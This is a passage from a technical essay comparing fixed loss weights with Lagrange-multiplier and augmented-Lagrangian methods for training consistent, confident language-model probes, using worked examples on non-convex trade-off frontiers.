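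The multiplier is also the rate at which the lowest achievable indecision falls as the cap rises. At ε = 0.04 the multiplier is 1, so raising the cap to 0.05 lowers D by slightly less than 0.01. At ε = 0.01 it is 2.25, so a small increase in the cap lowers D more than it would at 0.04.

Even on a convex frontier, evenly spaced points often correspond to very unevenly spaced weights, because the weight depends on the slope of the curve, as Das and Dennis explain. On the inseparable pair, caps of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to weights of about 1.85, 9.7 and 74.

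### A frontier that bends the wrong way

Suppose a model always gives the negation of a statement a probability of 0.5, perhaps because it handles the wording poorly, and training can only change the probability p of the statement itself. The incoherence is (p + 0.5 − 1)² = (p − 0.5)², and the indecision is the entropy H(p) in bits. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, indecision falls but incoherence rises.

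The table shows the total, (p − 0.5)² + w·H(p), at three weights.

| p | Incoherence | Entropy | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.25 | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.971 | 0.204 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.881 | 0.216 | 0.260 | 0.304 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.722 | 0.234 | 0.270 | 0.307 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.469 | 0.254 | 0.277 | 0.301 |
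| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The total is always lowest at one of the ends. Weights below 0.25 give p = 0.5, weights above 0.25 give p = 1, and at exactly 0.25 the two ends tie. This follows from the segment argument, because every p between the ends lies above the segment joining them, C = (1 − H)/4, since H(p) is greater than 4p(1 − p) there. For example, p = 0.7 has an entropy of 0.881 bits and an incoherence of 0.04, while the segment's height at that entropy is 0.030.

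A cap of 0.04 gives p = 0.7 directly, because it limits p to at most 0.2 above 0.5, and the largest allowed p has the lowest entropy, 0.881 bits. No fixed weight gives this answer. As the weight changes, the model jumps from complete hedging to complete confidence, and a finer search only locates the jump more precisely.

Gradient descent makes the behaviour harder to diagnose. At w = 0.3 the total is lowest at p = 1 but peaks at p = 0.8, so training that starts below 0.8 moves down to 0.5, and training that starts above it moves up to 1. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova compare training to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. Changing the weight changes the tilt, but if the frontier bulges away from the origin, the pebble still rolls into one of two corners. They add that real frontiers often have both convex and concave stretches,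 so a slight change in weight can make the result jump from one convex stretch to another.

Knowing the correct multiplier does not help if the weight stays fixed. At p = 0.7, the slope of the frontier corresponds to a weight of 0.327, but with the weight fixed at that value, p = 0.7 has the highest total loss of any p between 0.5 and 1. In a second post, Degrave and Korshunova show the same failure when a user first solves for the multiplier and then trains with it. Some of their runs ended far outside the constraint.

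Ramirez and colleagues give a textbook version, adapted from those posts, in which the user minimizes cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε for x between 0 and π/2. The possible outcomes form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so every fixed weight puts x at one end of the range, while the constrained solution lies between the ends.

### The choice of loss affects the shape

The dent in the frontier depends partly on how one measures indecision. With the symmetric confidence loss of Farquhar and colleagues, the indecision in the stuck-negation example is (1 − p)². The frontier becomes C = (0.5 − √D)², which is convex, and minimizing the weighted sum gives

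p = (0.5 + w)/(1 + w)

A weight of 2/3 now gives p = 0.7, so a user who sees a jump can try another confidence loss before abandoning fixed weights. The cap of 0.04 gives p = 0.7 with either measure, because both rank the possible answers in the same order.

Correcting the probabilities before measuring entropy, as Hess and Levine suggest, does not remove the dent here. The nearest valid probability for the statement is (p + 0.5)/2, which runs from 0.5 to 0.75. The jump then occurs at a weight of about 1.32 instead of 0.25, and still no fixed weight reaches the values in between.

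The CCS losses can also produce a dent if training has to choose between separate directions. For example, we can add a third direction, which gives (0.8, 0.36), to the earlier two, which gave (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3).

| Output | Coherence loss | Confidence loss | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.16 | Weights below 4/7 |
| (0.8, 0.36) | 0.0256 | 0.1296 | No weight |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.04 | 0.09 | Weights above 4/7 |

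A cap of 0.03 selects (0.8, 0.36). No weight does, because the segment between the other two outcomes passes below it.

De Weer and colleagues found dents with a similar origin when they optimized the shapes of load-bearing structures for pairs of goals such as low weight and low stress. Each locally optimal type of design had its own frontier, and the overall frontier was made up of pieces of these, with gaps and dents where one type replaced another. A probe that can settle on several distinct directions has the same structure, although nobody appears to have mapped the frontier of a CCS probe this way.

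Korshunova and Degrave warn that the frontier may not be convex even when the loss is convex in a model's outputs, because the frontier depends on which outputs the model can produce. They consider it infeasible to prove convexity for neural networks.

### Treating questions differently

The stuck-negation example assumes one value of p for all questions. A flexible model may be able to answer different questions differently, which considerably weakens the case against fixed weights.

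Suppose a data set contains many questions of this kind and the cap of 0.04 applies to the average incoherence. The model could answer 16% of them with p = 1 and the other 84% with p = 0.5. Average incoherence is then 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, and average entropy is 0.84 bits, lower than the 0.881 bits from answering every question with p = 0.7. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between the two extremes, so averaging removes the dent in the trade-off curve.

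The questions do not have to divide exactly into the mixture's proportions. With only ten questions, the best allowed combination is one answer at p = 1, one at about 0.89 and eight at 0.5, for an average of 0.851 bits.

A random choice can produce the same mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that uses one network with probability t and another otherwise. Its expected losses are the weighted averages of the two networks' losses, which makes the frontier convex. In the example, the system would answer 100% with probability 0.16 and 50% otherwise. This works only if the user receives one of these two answers, because averaging them into a single probability of 0.58 raises the entropy to 0.98 bits.

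#### The duality gap

Optimization theorists describe the dent with the duality gap. For any multiplier λ, the minimum of H + λ(C − 0.04) is a lower bound on the entropy that the cap allows. With one p for all questions, this bound is 0.21λ for λ up to 4 and 1 − 0.04λ beyond that. The bound is highest at λ = 4 (w = 0.25), where it equals 0.84. The true optimum is 0.881, so the duality gap is 0.041 bits. The mixture of answers closes the gap by reaching exactly 0.84.

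Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, prove a general version for classification, in which the duality gap is zero even if the losses are not convex. The result requires a decomposable model class, which means that for any two predictors in the class, the class also contains one that copies the first on a chosen set of inputs and the second on all others. It also requires that no single input has positive probability, so that the inputs can be split in any proportion, and that some predictor strictly satisfies the constraints.

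Actual networks have a finite number of parameters and only approximate such a class. Chamon and colleagues bound the remaining gap by

(1 + m)·M·ν

where m is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly modified problem, M limits how fast the losses change with the model's output, and ν measures how far the network may be from a predictor in the richer class. A more flexible network has a smaller ν and therefore a smaller gap. Demanding constraints increase m and loosen the bound.

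This is more reassuring for someone who fine-tunes a large model under an average cap than for someone who trains a probe. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, point out that decomposable classes are enormous because they contain functions that switch abruptly between any two behaviours. Classes with a fixed number of parameters are not decomposable, and neither are classes of smooth functions. A CCS probe uses one θ and one b for all questions, so it cannot give confident answers to 16% of them and uncertain answers to the rest unless their activations happen to differ in a suitable way. The theory also requires a large class, whereas smaller classes generalize more reliably from limited data.

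#### A closed gap does not select a model

Even without a duality gap, training with the correct weight may not produce the intended model. At w = 0.25, complete hedging, complete confidence and every mixture of the two have the same minimum total loss of 0.25. The intended model is one of these mixtures, but training could just as well return complete confidence, whose incoherence of 0.25 is more than six times the cap.

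Rahimi and colleagues analyse this problem in general. The optimal multiplier determines only an average of the constraint values of several near-optimal predictors, but a training run returns a single predictor. The difficulty disappears if the lower bound is a smooth function of the multiplier at its peak. In the example, the bound has a corner at λ = 4, where its slope changes from 0.21 to −0.04, because complete confidence exceeds the cap by 0.21 and complete hedging stays 0.04 below it.

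Real questions are less uniform, which makes fixed weights work better. If the model handles some negations better than others, different questions become confident at different weights, so average confidence changes in many small steps instead of one jump.

The user may not want the mixture. In the example, nothing distinguishes the 16% of questions that receive confident answers from the rest, and the two probabilities for each of them add up to 1.5. A cap of 0.04 on every question rules this out and restores the answer p = 0.7. No weight can reproduce that result, even if each question has its own weight, because the frontier for each question is still dented. The case against weights is therefore strongest when the cap applies to each question or when the probe is too limited to treat questions differently.

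### Evidence from multi-task learning

Most direct tests of weighted sums come from multi-task learning, where developers train one network on several tasks and add up the losses. Hu and colleagues studied linear networks with a shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, so the frontier is a single point that minimizes the weighted sum for any choice of weights. This resembles CCS on pairs that the probe can separate.

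When a network has fewer hidden units than tasks, the tasks compete for capacity. Hu and colleagues show that with a single hidden unit, the attainable outcomes form several curved surfaces, and that balanced outcomes can lie in valleys between these surfaces, where no combination of loss weights can reach them. They trained such a network to predict three torques from a robot-arm data set, using 100,000 random combinations of loss weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the frontier, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. Two algorithms designed for multiple objectives found balanced solutions in the middle.

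They also show that, with one hidden unit, weights can reach the whole frontier if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two predictions are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the frontier, this condition is also necessary. For three tasks, flipping one prediction changes the signs of two correlations, so if an odd number of correlations are negative, at least one will remain negative whichever predictions are flipped.

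With two tasks, however, the condition always holds, because flipping the sign of one prediction can make a negative correlation positive. The negative result therefore does not show that one coherence loss and one confidence loss will conflict in this way. It is more relevant when a developer gives separate weights to several consistency rules, such as one for negations and one for conjunctions. Even then it is an analogy, because the theorem concerns squared errors on labelled tasks. Hu and colleagues note that they cover only linear networks whose hidden layer has either one unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks.

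#### The defence of weighted sums

In practice, simple sums often do well. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared the plain sum of task losses with several specialized optimizers in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. With standard regularization and stabilization techniques, the plain sum matched or beat the specialized optimizers in common supervised and reinforcement learning settings. They suggest that many of these optimizers work partly because they act as regularizers.

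*AHA* (2025), which presents a system for detecting highlights in video, similarly defends its fixed weights as keeping training stable and avoiding the computation needed to adjust weights at every step. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares a weighted sum with an algorithm that does not require convexity, on a task of reducing bias in predictions from census data. The weighted sum produced much the same frontier but needed more runs to cover it.

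These results make it unlikely that dents in the frontier ruin most weighted training. However, Kurin and colleagues measured how well the trained models performed, not whether a user can obtain a particular balance. A developer who only wants a good probe may never notice that part of the frontier is missing, but one who must keep incoherence below 0.04 may find that the only available solutions are far from that level.

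*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that allocate resources under changing preferences, reports that weighted sums were ineffective on non-convex frontiers. A smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarization was the most robust method on strongly non-convex ones. Tchebycheff scalarization also uses fixed weights, but it minimizes the largest of the weighted losses, measured from their ideal values, instead of their sum. In the stuck-negation example, this means minimizing the larger of (p − 0.5)² and w·H(p). The minimum is where the two are equal, so a weight of about 0.045 gives p = 0.7. A user who prefers fixed weights can therefore reach points in a dent in the frontier by changing how the losses are combined, but still has to find the right weight.

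### Why weights need retuning

A weight can also give the wrong balance on a frontier without dents, because the weight that produces a given level of incoherence depends on the data. Suppose a share u of the pairs in a data set is inseparable and the probe reaches zero loss on the rest. The average total is

u·[(2p − 1)² + w·p²]

The factor u does not affect where the minimum lies, so a given weight produces the same p on every unclear pair, whatever their number. Average incoherence is u·(2p − 1)², which does depend on u. To bring it to a target ε, the user needs

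w = 4s/(1 − s), where s = √(ε/u)

| Share of unclear pairs | Weight for an average incoherence of 0.01 | p on each unclear pair at that weight | Average incoherence at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.024 |

A developer who tunes the weight to 1.85 on the data set with 10% unclear pairs and reuses it on the one with 60% gets an average incoherence of 0.06, six times the target. Reusing the 60% set's weight of 0.59 on the 10% set gives about 0.0017, far stricter than necessary. A developer who instead caps average incoherence at 0.01 can use the same cap for both data sets.

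Changes of scale cause similar trouble. Computing entropy in nats instead of bits changes the critical weight in the stuck-negation example from 0.25 to 0.36, but doesn't change a cap on incoherence. Ramirez and colleagues argue that weights rarely transfer between architectures or data sets for this kind of reason, and that the problem grows when several weights have to be chosen together. Finding a new weight usually means retraining the model several times.

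Thresholds do not transfer perfectly either. In the table, the same average cap allows p = 0.34 on each unclear pair in one data set and 0.44 in the other. When unclear pairs are rare, each can be more incoherent because the many clear pairs lower the average. If unclear pairs make up less than 1% of the data, a cap of 0.01 has no effect, and the probe can reject both the statement and its negation on every unclear pair.

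A fixed weight of 1 gives p = 0.4 on unclear pairs in both data sets, so it treats individual questions the same way while the average varies. A cap of 0.04 on every pair does the same. The user therefore has to decide whether to hold the average or the treatment of each question constant across data sets.

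## Training with a threshold instead of a weight

To train under a cap, a developer can let the weight on the coherence loss change during training until the model meets the cap. Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting with this approach for large neural networks when the constraint has no structure to exploit. To minimize indecision D subject to C ≤ ε, it uses the Lagrangian

L = D + λ(C − ε)

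Training changes the model's parameters to lower L and the multiplier λ to raise L. Whenever C is above ε, L increases with λ, so training keeps raising λ, the weight on incoherence.

### The algorithm

The multiplier usually starts at zero. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Measure the violation, C − ε.
2. Add η times the violation to λ, where η is a step size, known as the dual step size. This raises λ if the model is too incoherent and lowers it if the model is within the cap.
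3. If λ has become negative, set it to zero.
4. Update the model's parameters to lower D + λC, usually with one gradient step.

A fixed penalty weight is the special case η = 0, in which λ never leaves its starting value.

For the inseparable pair, D = p² and C = (2p − 1)². If step 4 finds the exact minimum each time, the result is p = 2λ/(1 + 4λ), with an incoherence of 1/(1 + 4λ)². The table shows a run with a cap of 0.04, λ starting at 0.5 and η = 5.

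| Round | λ | p | Incoherence | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.387 | 0.051 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.392 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.395 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.000 |

The run ends at λ = 1, the matching weight for this cap, although the user specified only the cap.

Some published methods keep λ positive by passing it through an exponential or a similar function. Degrave and Korshunova advise against this because λ should be able to reach exactly zero when the model satisfies the constraint. If λ stays positive, training keeps reducing incoherence after the model is within the cap, which makes the model less confident.

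### Where the plain method fails

The algorithm has trouble where the frontier is nonconvex. In the stuck-negation example, with entropy as the measure of indecision, a cap of 0.04 gives p = 0.7. The matching weight λ is about 3.06, but at that weight p = 0.7 is a local maximum of the weighted total. The second derivative of the Lagrangian there is about −0.76, so gradient descent moves away from the point.

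Adjusting λ during training does not fix this. Exact minimization gives p = 1 when λ is below 4 and p = 0.5 when it is above 4. If η = 1, λ rises by 0.21 per round while p = 1 and falls by 0.04 per round while p = 0.5. The model is therefore fully confident in about 16% of rounds and fully hedged in the rest. Its incoherence averages 0.04, the threshold the user set, but no single round produces the intended model.

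Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe the general problem in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. The correct solution to a constrained problem can be a point where the Lagrangian curves downward in directions that would break the constraint, and plain descent on the model with ascent on λ cannot settle there.

#### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian adds a term that penalizes any distance from the cap:

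D + λ(C − ε) + (c/2)(C − ε)²

The new term and its slope are both zero at the solution, so the term does not move it. The term adds curvature equal to c times the square of the incoherence's slope. In the example that slope is 0.4, so the added curvature is 0.16c, which outweighs the −0.76 once c exceeds about 4.7. Above that value, p = 0.7 is a local minimum, and training that starts close enough can reach it.

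It is not yet the lowest point overall, because full confidence, p = 1, has a lower total until c exceeds about 10.9. Between those two values of c, the result depends on where training starts.

With c = 20 and the usual choice of η = c, exact minimization starting from λ = 0 gives p = 1, 0.5, 0.63, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.70 in successive rounds, while λ takes the values 0, 4.2, 3.4, 2.96, 3.09 and 3.05. The run starts with the same jump between extremes as the plain method but then settles at the intended answer.

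When the constraint is a cap rather than an exact target, the standard version stops the added terms from affecting training once C falls below ε − λ/c. Otherwise, the squared term would push C back up toward the cap when the model is very coherent.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien cite a classical result that, under standard regularity conditions, every strict local solution becomes a local minimum once c is large enough. The required size depends on the solution, which the user doesn't know in advance. But a very large c makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others, so training has to take tiny steps. A common approach is to start with a moderate c and raise it when violations stop shrinking.

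Gong, Liu and Liu (2021) are more sceptical in *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*, pointing out that the added term may not help if the squared violation is itself non-convex. This is consistent with the classical result, which applies only near a solution, but it means that training may never get that close.

### Oscillation and damping

Even where the Lagrangian curves upward, λ can oscillate, for example when the dual step size η is too large. On the inseparable pair, each round multiplies a small error in λ by about 1 − 0.064η. With η = 5 the error shrinks by about a third per round, and with η = 0.1 it takes some 360 rounds to fall by a factor of ten. Above η = 31.25 the error grows. At η = 35, λ ends up alternating between about 0.80 and 1.38, and incoherence between 0.056 and 0.024. The two incoherence values average 0.04, so a smoothed graph of the training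 log would hide the oscillation.

Another cause is delay. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) explains that the multiplier is a running total of past violations. If incoherence stays above the cap for a long time, λ grows large, and it stays large for a while after the model meets the cap. During that time it pushes incoherence far below ε, making the model more hesitant than it needs to be. Then λ falls too far and the cycle can start again.

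PI control, short for proportional-integral control, reduces these swings by also responding to the latest change in the violation. If vₜ is the violation in round t, the update is

λ ← λ + η·vₜ + κ·(vₜ − vₜ₋₁)

with negative results set to zero as before. Suppose η = κ = 1 and the violation falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The plain update would raise λ by 0.02, but PI control lowers it by 0.01, because the model is already approaching the cap quickly.

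Momentum, which many optimizers use to speed up ordinary training, tends to keep raising λ strongly even while the violation is shrinking. Sohrabi and colleagues compared several update rules for λ on a small classification problem with known correct multipliers. Only PI control reached them. Plain ascent, momentum and the optimizer Adam all failed, even with their best settings. A developer who already uses Adam for the model should therefore not assume that it suits λ.

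Sohrabi and colleagues also measured the harm from overshooting. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier, requiring that at most 30% of each constrained layer remain active.

| Update rule for λ | Distance from the cap, across layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 5.2 to 27.8 points below | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| PI control | 1.7 points below to 0.1 above | 95.1% | 86.2% |

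Plain ascent met the cap everywhere but removed far more of the network than necessary. The suggested way to tune PI control is to choose a large κ and then try several values of η around one that suits plain ascent. If κ is too large, training stops short of the constraint.

PI control and the augmented Lagrangian are closely related. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for exact targets the two produce the same sequence of models if κ = c and the starting values match. For caps, the sequences can differ, but the methods settle at the same solutions. Both results require the model to take a single gradient step between updates of λ. If it takes several, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian. The condition matters for the inseparable pair, where adding PI control with exact minimization at η = 35 makes the solution less stable, and the remedy is a smaller η.

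Damping also works on the quarter-circle problem from the previous section, which no fixed weight can solve. Ramirez and colleagues found that PI control reached the constrained solution at every cap they tested. Without damping, training either oscillated around the solution or stopped at one end of the range.

### Noisy measurements and impossible caps

When a data set is large, developers have to estimate the violation from small batches. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a typical example, a primal-dual algorithm that shortens a language model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy within a tolerance of a reference model's. The algorithm re-estimates both accuracies from each batch.

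The noise can be as large as the quantity of interest. If incoherence is 0.4 on 10% of pairs and zero on the rest, the true average is 0.04, and the average over a batch of 64 pairs has a standard error of 0.015. Most of this noise cancels out as λ accumulates it. But when λ is near zero, the rule against negative values discards downward errors and keeps upward ones, so λ stays positive on average even if the model is safely within the cap.

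PI control amplifies noise because κ multiplies the change in the violation from one batch to the next. Sohrabi and colleagues saw this when they trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across demographic groups. The noise appeared even though they updated λ only once per pass through the data and measured the violation on the whole training set. Using a moving average instead of the latest violation in the κ term stabilized the multipliers. Plain ascent and the smoothed controller both reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%, but the smoothed controller had higher training accuracy (92.4% versus 89%).

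If a developer estimates a language model's p⁺ and p⁻ by sampling answers and counting how many are "yes", sampling error inflates the squared incoherence, and larger batches do not solve this. With ten samples for each and true probabilities of 0.5, the measured incoherence averages 0.05 even if the model is perfectly coherent, so a cap of 0.04 would appear to be permanently violated. Reading the probabilities directly from the model's output avoids this problem.

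Some caps are impossible to meet, and Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often indicates one. For example, neither of the two probe directions compared earlier can meet an entropy cap of 0.5 bits. The more confident one has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the violation is always at least 0.22 bits and λ rises by at least 0.22η in every round.

One remedy is to relax the cap. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces ε with ε + u and adds a penalty of βu² to the loss, so that training chooses the slack u. In the example with two directions, u would settle at 0.22 and λ at 0.44β instead of growing without bound. This brings back a weight, β, but the user can still see from u how far the model is from the original cap.

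These problems look different in a training log:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| λ and incoherence rise and fall in repeated waves | λ reacts too strongly or too late | A smaller η, or PI control |
| Answers flip between 50% and certainty while incoherence averages about ε | The Lagrangian curves downward at the solution | The augmented Lagrangian, with a larger c |
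| λ is still rising slowly when training ends, and the violation is shrinking | η is too small | A larger η or longer training |
| λ moves erratically, but incoherence on the full data set is steady | Batch noise | Smoothing, or fewer and more exact updates of λ |
| λ keeps growing and the violation has stopped shrinking | The cap is impossible | A looser cap or a more flexible model |
| λ stays at zero and incoherence is below ε | The cap has no effect | A tighter cap, if more coherence is useful |
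| Incoherence stays at ε, but indecision barely improves | c is too large | A smaller c |

### Putting the constraint first

Degrave and Korshunova also describe a method that needs no multiplier. Each training step reduces only incoherence if incoherence is above the cap, and reduces indecision otherwise. In the stuck-negation example, this lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7 and keeps it there.

The method is easy to program but has several weaknesses. Satisfying the constraint can move the model to a point where the other loss has no slope. In the example, entropy is flat at p = 0.5, so a model that starts there stays there. Each time training switches to one loss, it can also undo progress on the other. Finally, the method is hard to use with small batches, because a single batch may exceed the cap when the data set as a whole does not.

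Gong and colleagues combine the two losses more smoothly. At every step their method computes a multiplier directly from the current slopes:

λ = max{0, [α(C − ε) − ∇D·∇C] / |∇C|²}

Here ∇D and ∇C are the gradients of the two losses, and α sets how quickly the model should approach the cap. In the stuck-negation example with α = 1, the formula gives λ = 3.06 at p = 0.7, and the model stays there. The update lowers p at p = 0.9 and raises it at p = 0.6, so training approaches the solution from both sides despite the downward curve. A model that starts at exactly p = 0.5 still gets stuck. The convergence proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, so they do not cover noisy batches.

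Developers do not need to program the multiplier methods themselves. *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that implements them for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework. The user supplies the loss and the violation for each batch, and the library updates the model and λ. It includes the augmented Lagrangian, PI control and a technique for constraints that have no gradient, such as a count of contradictions. That technique trains the model on a smooth substitute but updates λ using the true count.

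### Evidence from other tasks

Ramirez and colleagues provide the clearest comparisons between multipliers and fixed penalties. These comparisons test whether a user can obtain a chosen level of some quantity, though none involves coherence.

In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active, and accepted results within one percentage point of that limit. With a fixed penalty, they first tried a weak and a strong coefficient, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active. They then repeatedly halved the interval between the coefficients, reaching 50.5% after five more runs. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in a single run. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven penalized runs, so the constrained method's advantage here was that it needed fewer runs rather than that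 it produced a better model.

In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 artificial data points and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty coefficients and as dual step sizes.

| Method | Setting | Average probability | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
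| Fixed penalty | 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Multiplier | Any dual step size from 0.00215 to 100 | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the penalty coefficients tested hit the target, but 15 of the 20 dual step sizes did. The other five were too small for λ to grow in time, including one set to zero, which kept λ from changing at all. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a suitable coefficient. The problem was also unusually easy for a multiplier because every update used all the data, so there was no batch noise.

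The multiplier increased median running time by 5.2% in the classification experiment and 1.6% in the sparsity experiment, compared with a fixed penalty. Both increases were about as large as the variation across five runs. A coherence constraint should also add little running time, because a fixed penalty already requires the model to process both the statement and its negation.

### Consistency training for language models

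Most recent work on making language models consistent still uses penalties. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three general ways to train for consistency: a hard constraint, a regularizer with a fixed weight, and a projection toward the nearest consistent distribution. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses the regularizer approach. Its verifier judges chains of reasoning, using CCS-style losses for negation and terms that compare chains reaching the same answer or different ones.

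In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models with a penalty on the profit a bettor could make from the models' inconsistent probabilities. The penalty cut exploitable inconsistency between statements and their negations about 100-fold, but half the runs collapsed into an uninformative state. Adding a calibration term, which ties stated probabilities to known outcomes, prevented the collapse. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence was accompanied by near-maximal confidence on most items, which Dragonevskiy interprets partly as degeneration.

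A multiplier alone would not prevent the model from answering 50% to everything or from becoming confident in wrong answers. Minimizing indecision under a cap on incoherence discourages the first failure, but it would reward the second, because answers of 0% and 100% can be perfectly coherent and still wrong.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of multipliers in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They trained a detector that judges whether a document supports a claim, and paraphrased the training texts by translating them into French and back. One constraint limited how much the detector's prediction could change under paraphrasing, and another limited its error on the paraphrased texts. The average F1 score over 11 data sets, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, was 79.73 with multipliers and 77.29 with fixed weights.

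This is encouraging but does not show that a tolerated level works better than a weight. Lin and colleagues set both tolerances to zero. Since neither quantity can be negative, the violation could not be negative, and the multipliers could only rise. The method therefore behaved like a penalty whose weight increases during training. It also relied on correct labels, and better fixed weights might have closed some of the gap.

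Hounie and colleagues used non-zero thresholds, but for properties other than coherence. They fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters for three tasks: ranking search results, deciding when to call a tool, and refusing harmful requests. Their method uses an augmented Lagrangian with a separate multiplier for each training example. The table gives the average constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples, where lower is better.

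| Method | Ranking | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 105 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Cap on the average | 120 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Cap on every example | 2.4 | 9.4 | 0.09 |

An adjustable multiplier on the average did no better than a fixed penalty on these worst cases, and neither a tighter average cap nor a larger penalty helped much. Limits on individual examples did help. In the safety task, the model trained with these limits refused all the harmful test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With the other methods, the win rate fell by 9% to reach the same refusal rate.

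This fits the earlier warning that a model can meet a cap on average incoherence even when a few pairs are very incoherent. No published study appears to have trained a language model without labels under a non-zero cap on probabilistic incoherence, so how well the method works for that purpose is still unknown.

### Objections

One objection to multipliers is that a user who avoids choosing a weight has to choose a cap, a dual step size and often a damping coefficient instead. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a bad dual step size only makes training solve the intended problem poorly, while a bad penalty coefficient changes which problem it solves. A wide range of step sizes worked in their classification experiment, which supports this.

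The reply is less convincing for damping. In the stuck-negation example, c determines whether training can settle at p = 0.7, and for c between 4.7 and 10.9 the result also depends on the starting point. Still, these settings have a clear test of success, because we can check in the log whether the model has reached the cap, whereas a weighted run's log doesn't show whether the weight was right.

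Another objection is that the training dynamics are harder to manage. Ramirez and colleagues concede that training with multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and that it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution in non-convex problems. Weighted training has no such guarantee either, though it is simpler to run. It makes sense to try plain multiplier updates first and add damping only if oscillation appears in the log.

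The most serious objection is that a model can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, but add that requirements enforced with penalties need not generalize any better. Hounie and colleagues offer some reassurance, since they saw improvements on test examples, which had no multipliers of their own. However, they did not prove a limit on how much results on training and test data can differ.

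Coherence has an advantage here because checking it requires no labels. A developer can set aside some pairs and measure incoherence on them. With the spread assumed in the batch example, 900 pairs would give a standard error of 0.004. If the cap is 0.04 and incoherence on these pairs is 0.05, the developer can train again with a tighter cap. The developer can also update λ on data the model does not train on, as in a method by Cotter and colleagues that Ramirez and colleagues cite as one of the few aimed at this gap.

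Such checks only cover questions similar to the held-out ones. Roger's CCS probes, for example, were often incoherent on questions outside their training set, and a cap on incoherence over the training pairs would not have prevented that. A developer who plans to use a model on unfamiliar questions therefore needs to measure coherence on those questions too.

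## Holding entropy at a target

Researchers have compared fixed coefficients and targets most directly for the confidence loss, though in reinforcement learning. There, a model tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. This tends to make the model's choices almost deterministic before it has tried enough alternatives. The usual remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which changes the objective to reward + β·H, where H is the entropy of the model's choices and β is a fixed coefficient. The alternative is to choose a target for H and let training adjust the coefficient.

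Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, made this change for robot control. Their earlier algorithm had a coefficient, called the temperature, that they had to tune for each task because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which changes as the robot improves. The new version maximizes reward subject to a minimum average entropy, with the temperature as the Lagrange multiplier. They constrained the average because a robot should act more predictably in some situations than in others. They set no upper limit because maximizing reward already pushes the robot towards deterministic behaviour, which keeps entropy down at the minimum. Their default target was minus the number of action dimensions (for continuous actions, entropy can be negative), and automatic tuning worked well on all the simulated tasks.

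Some later work has gone back to tuning the target. In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) constrained entropy over a whole trajectory instead of at each step. On a simulated humanoid, this raised the average return from 10,829 with the method they built on to 12,542. However, they multiplied the (negative) entropy budget by 20 for two robots that fall over easily and left it unchanged for the rest.

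### Why a fixed coefficient fails in language models

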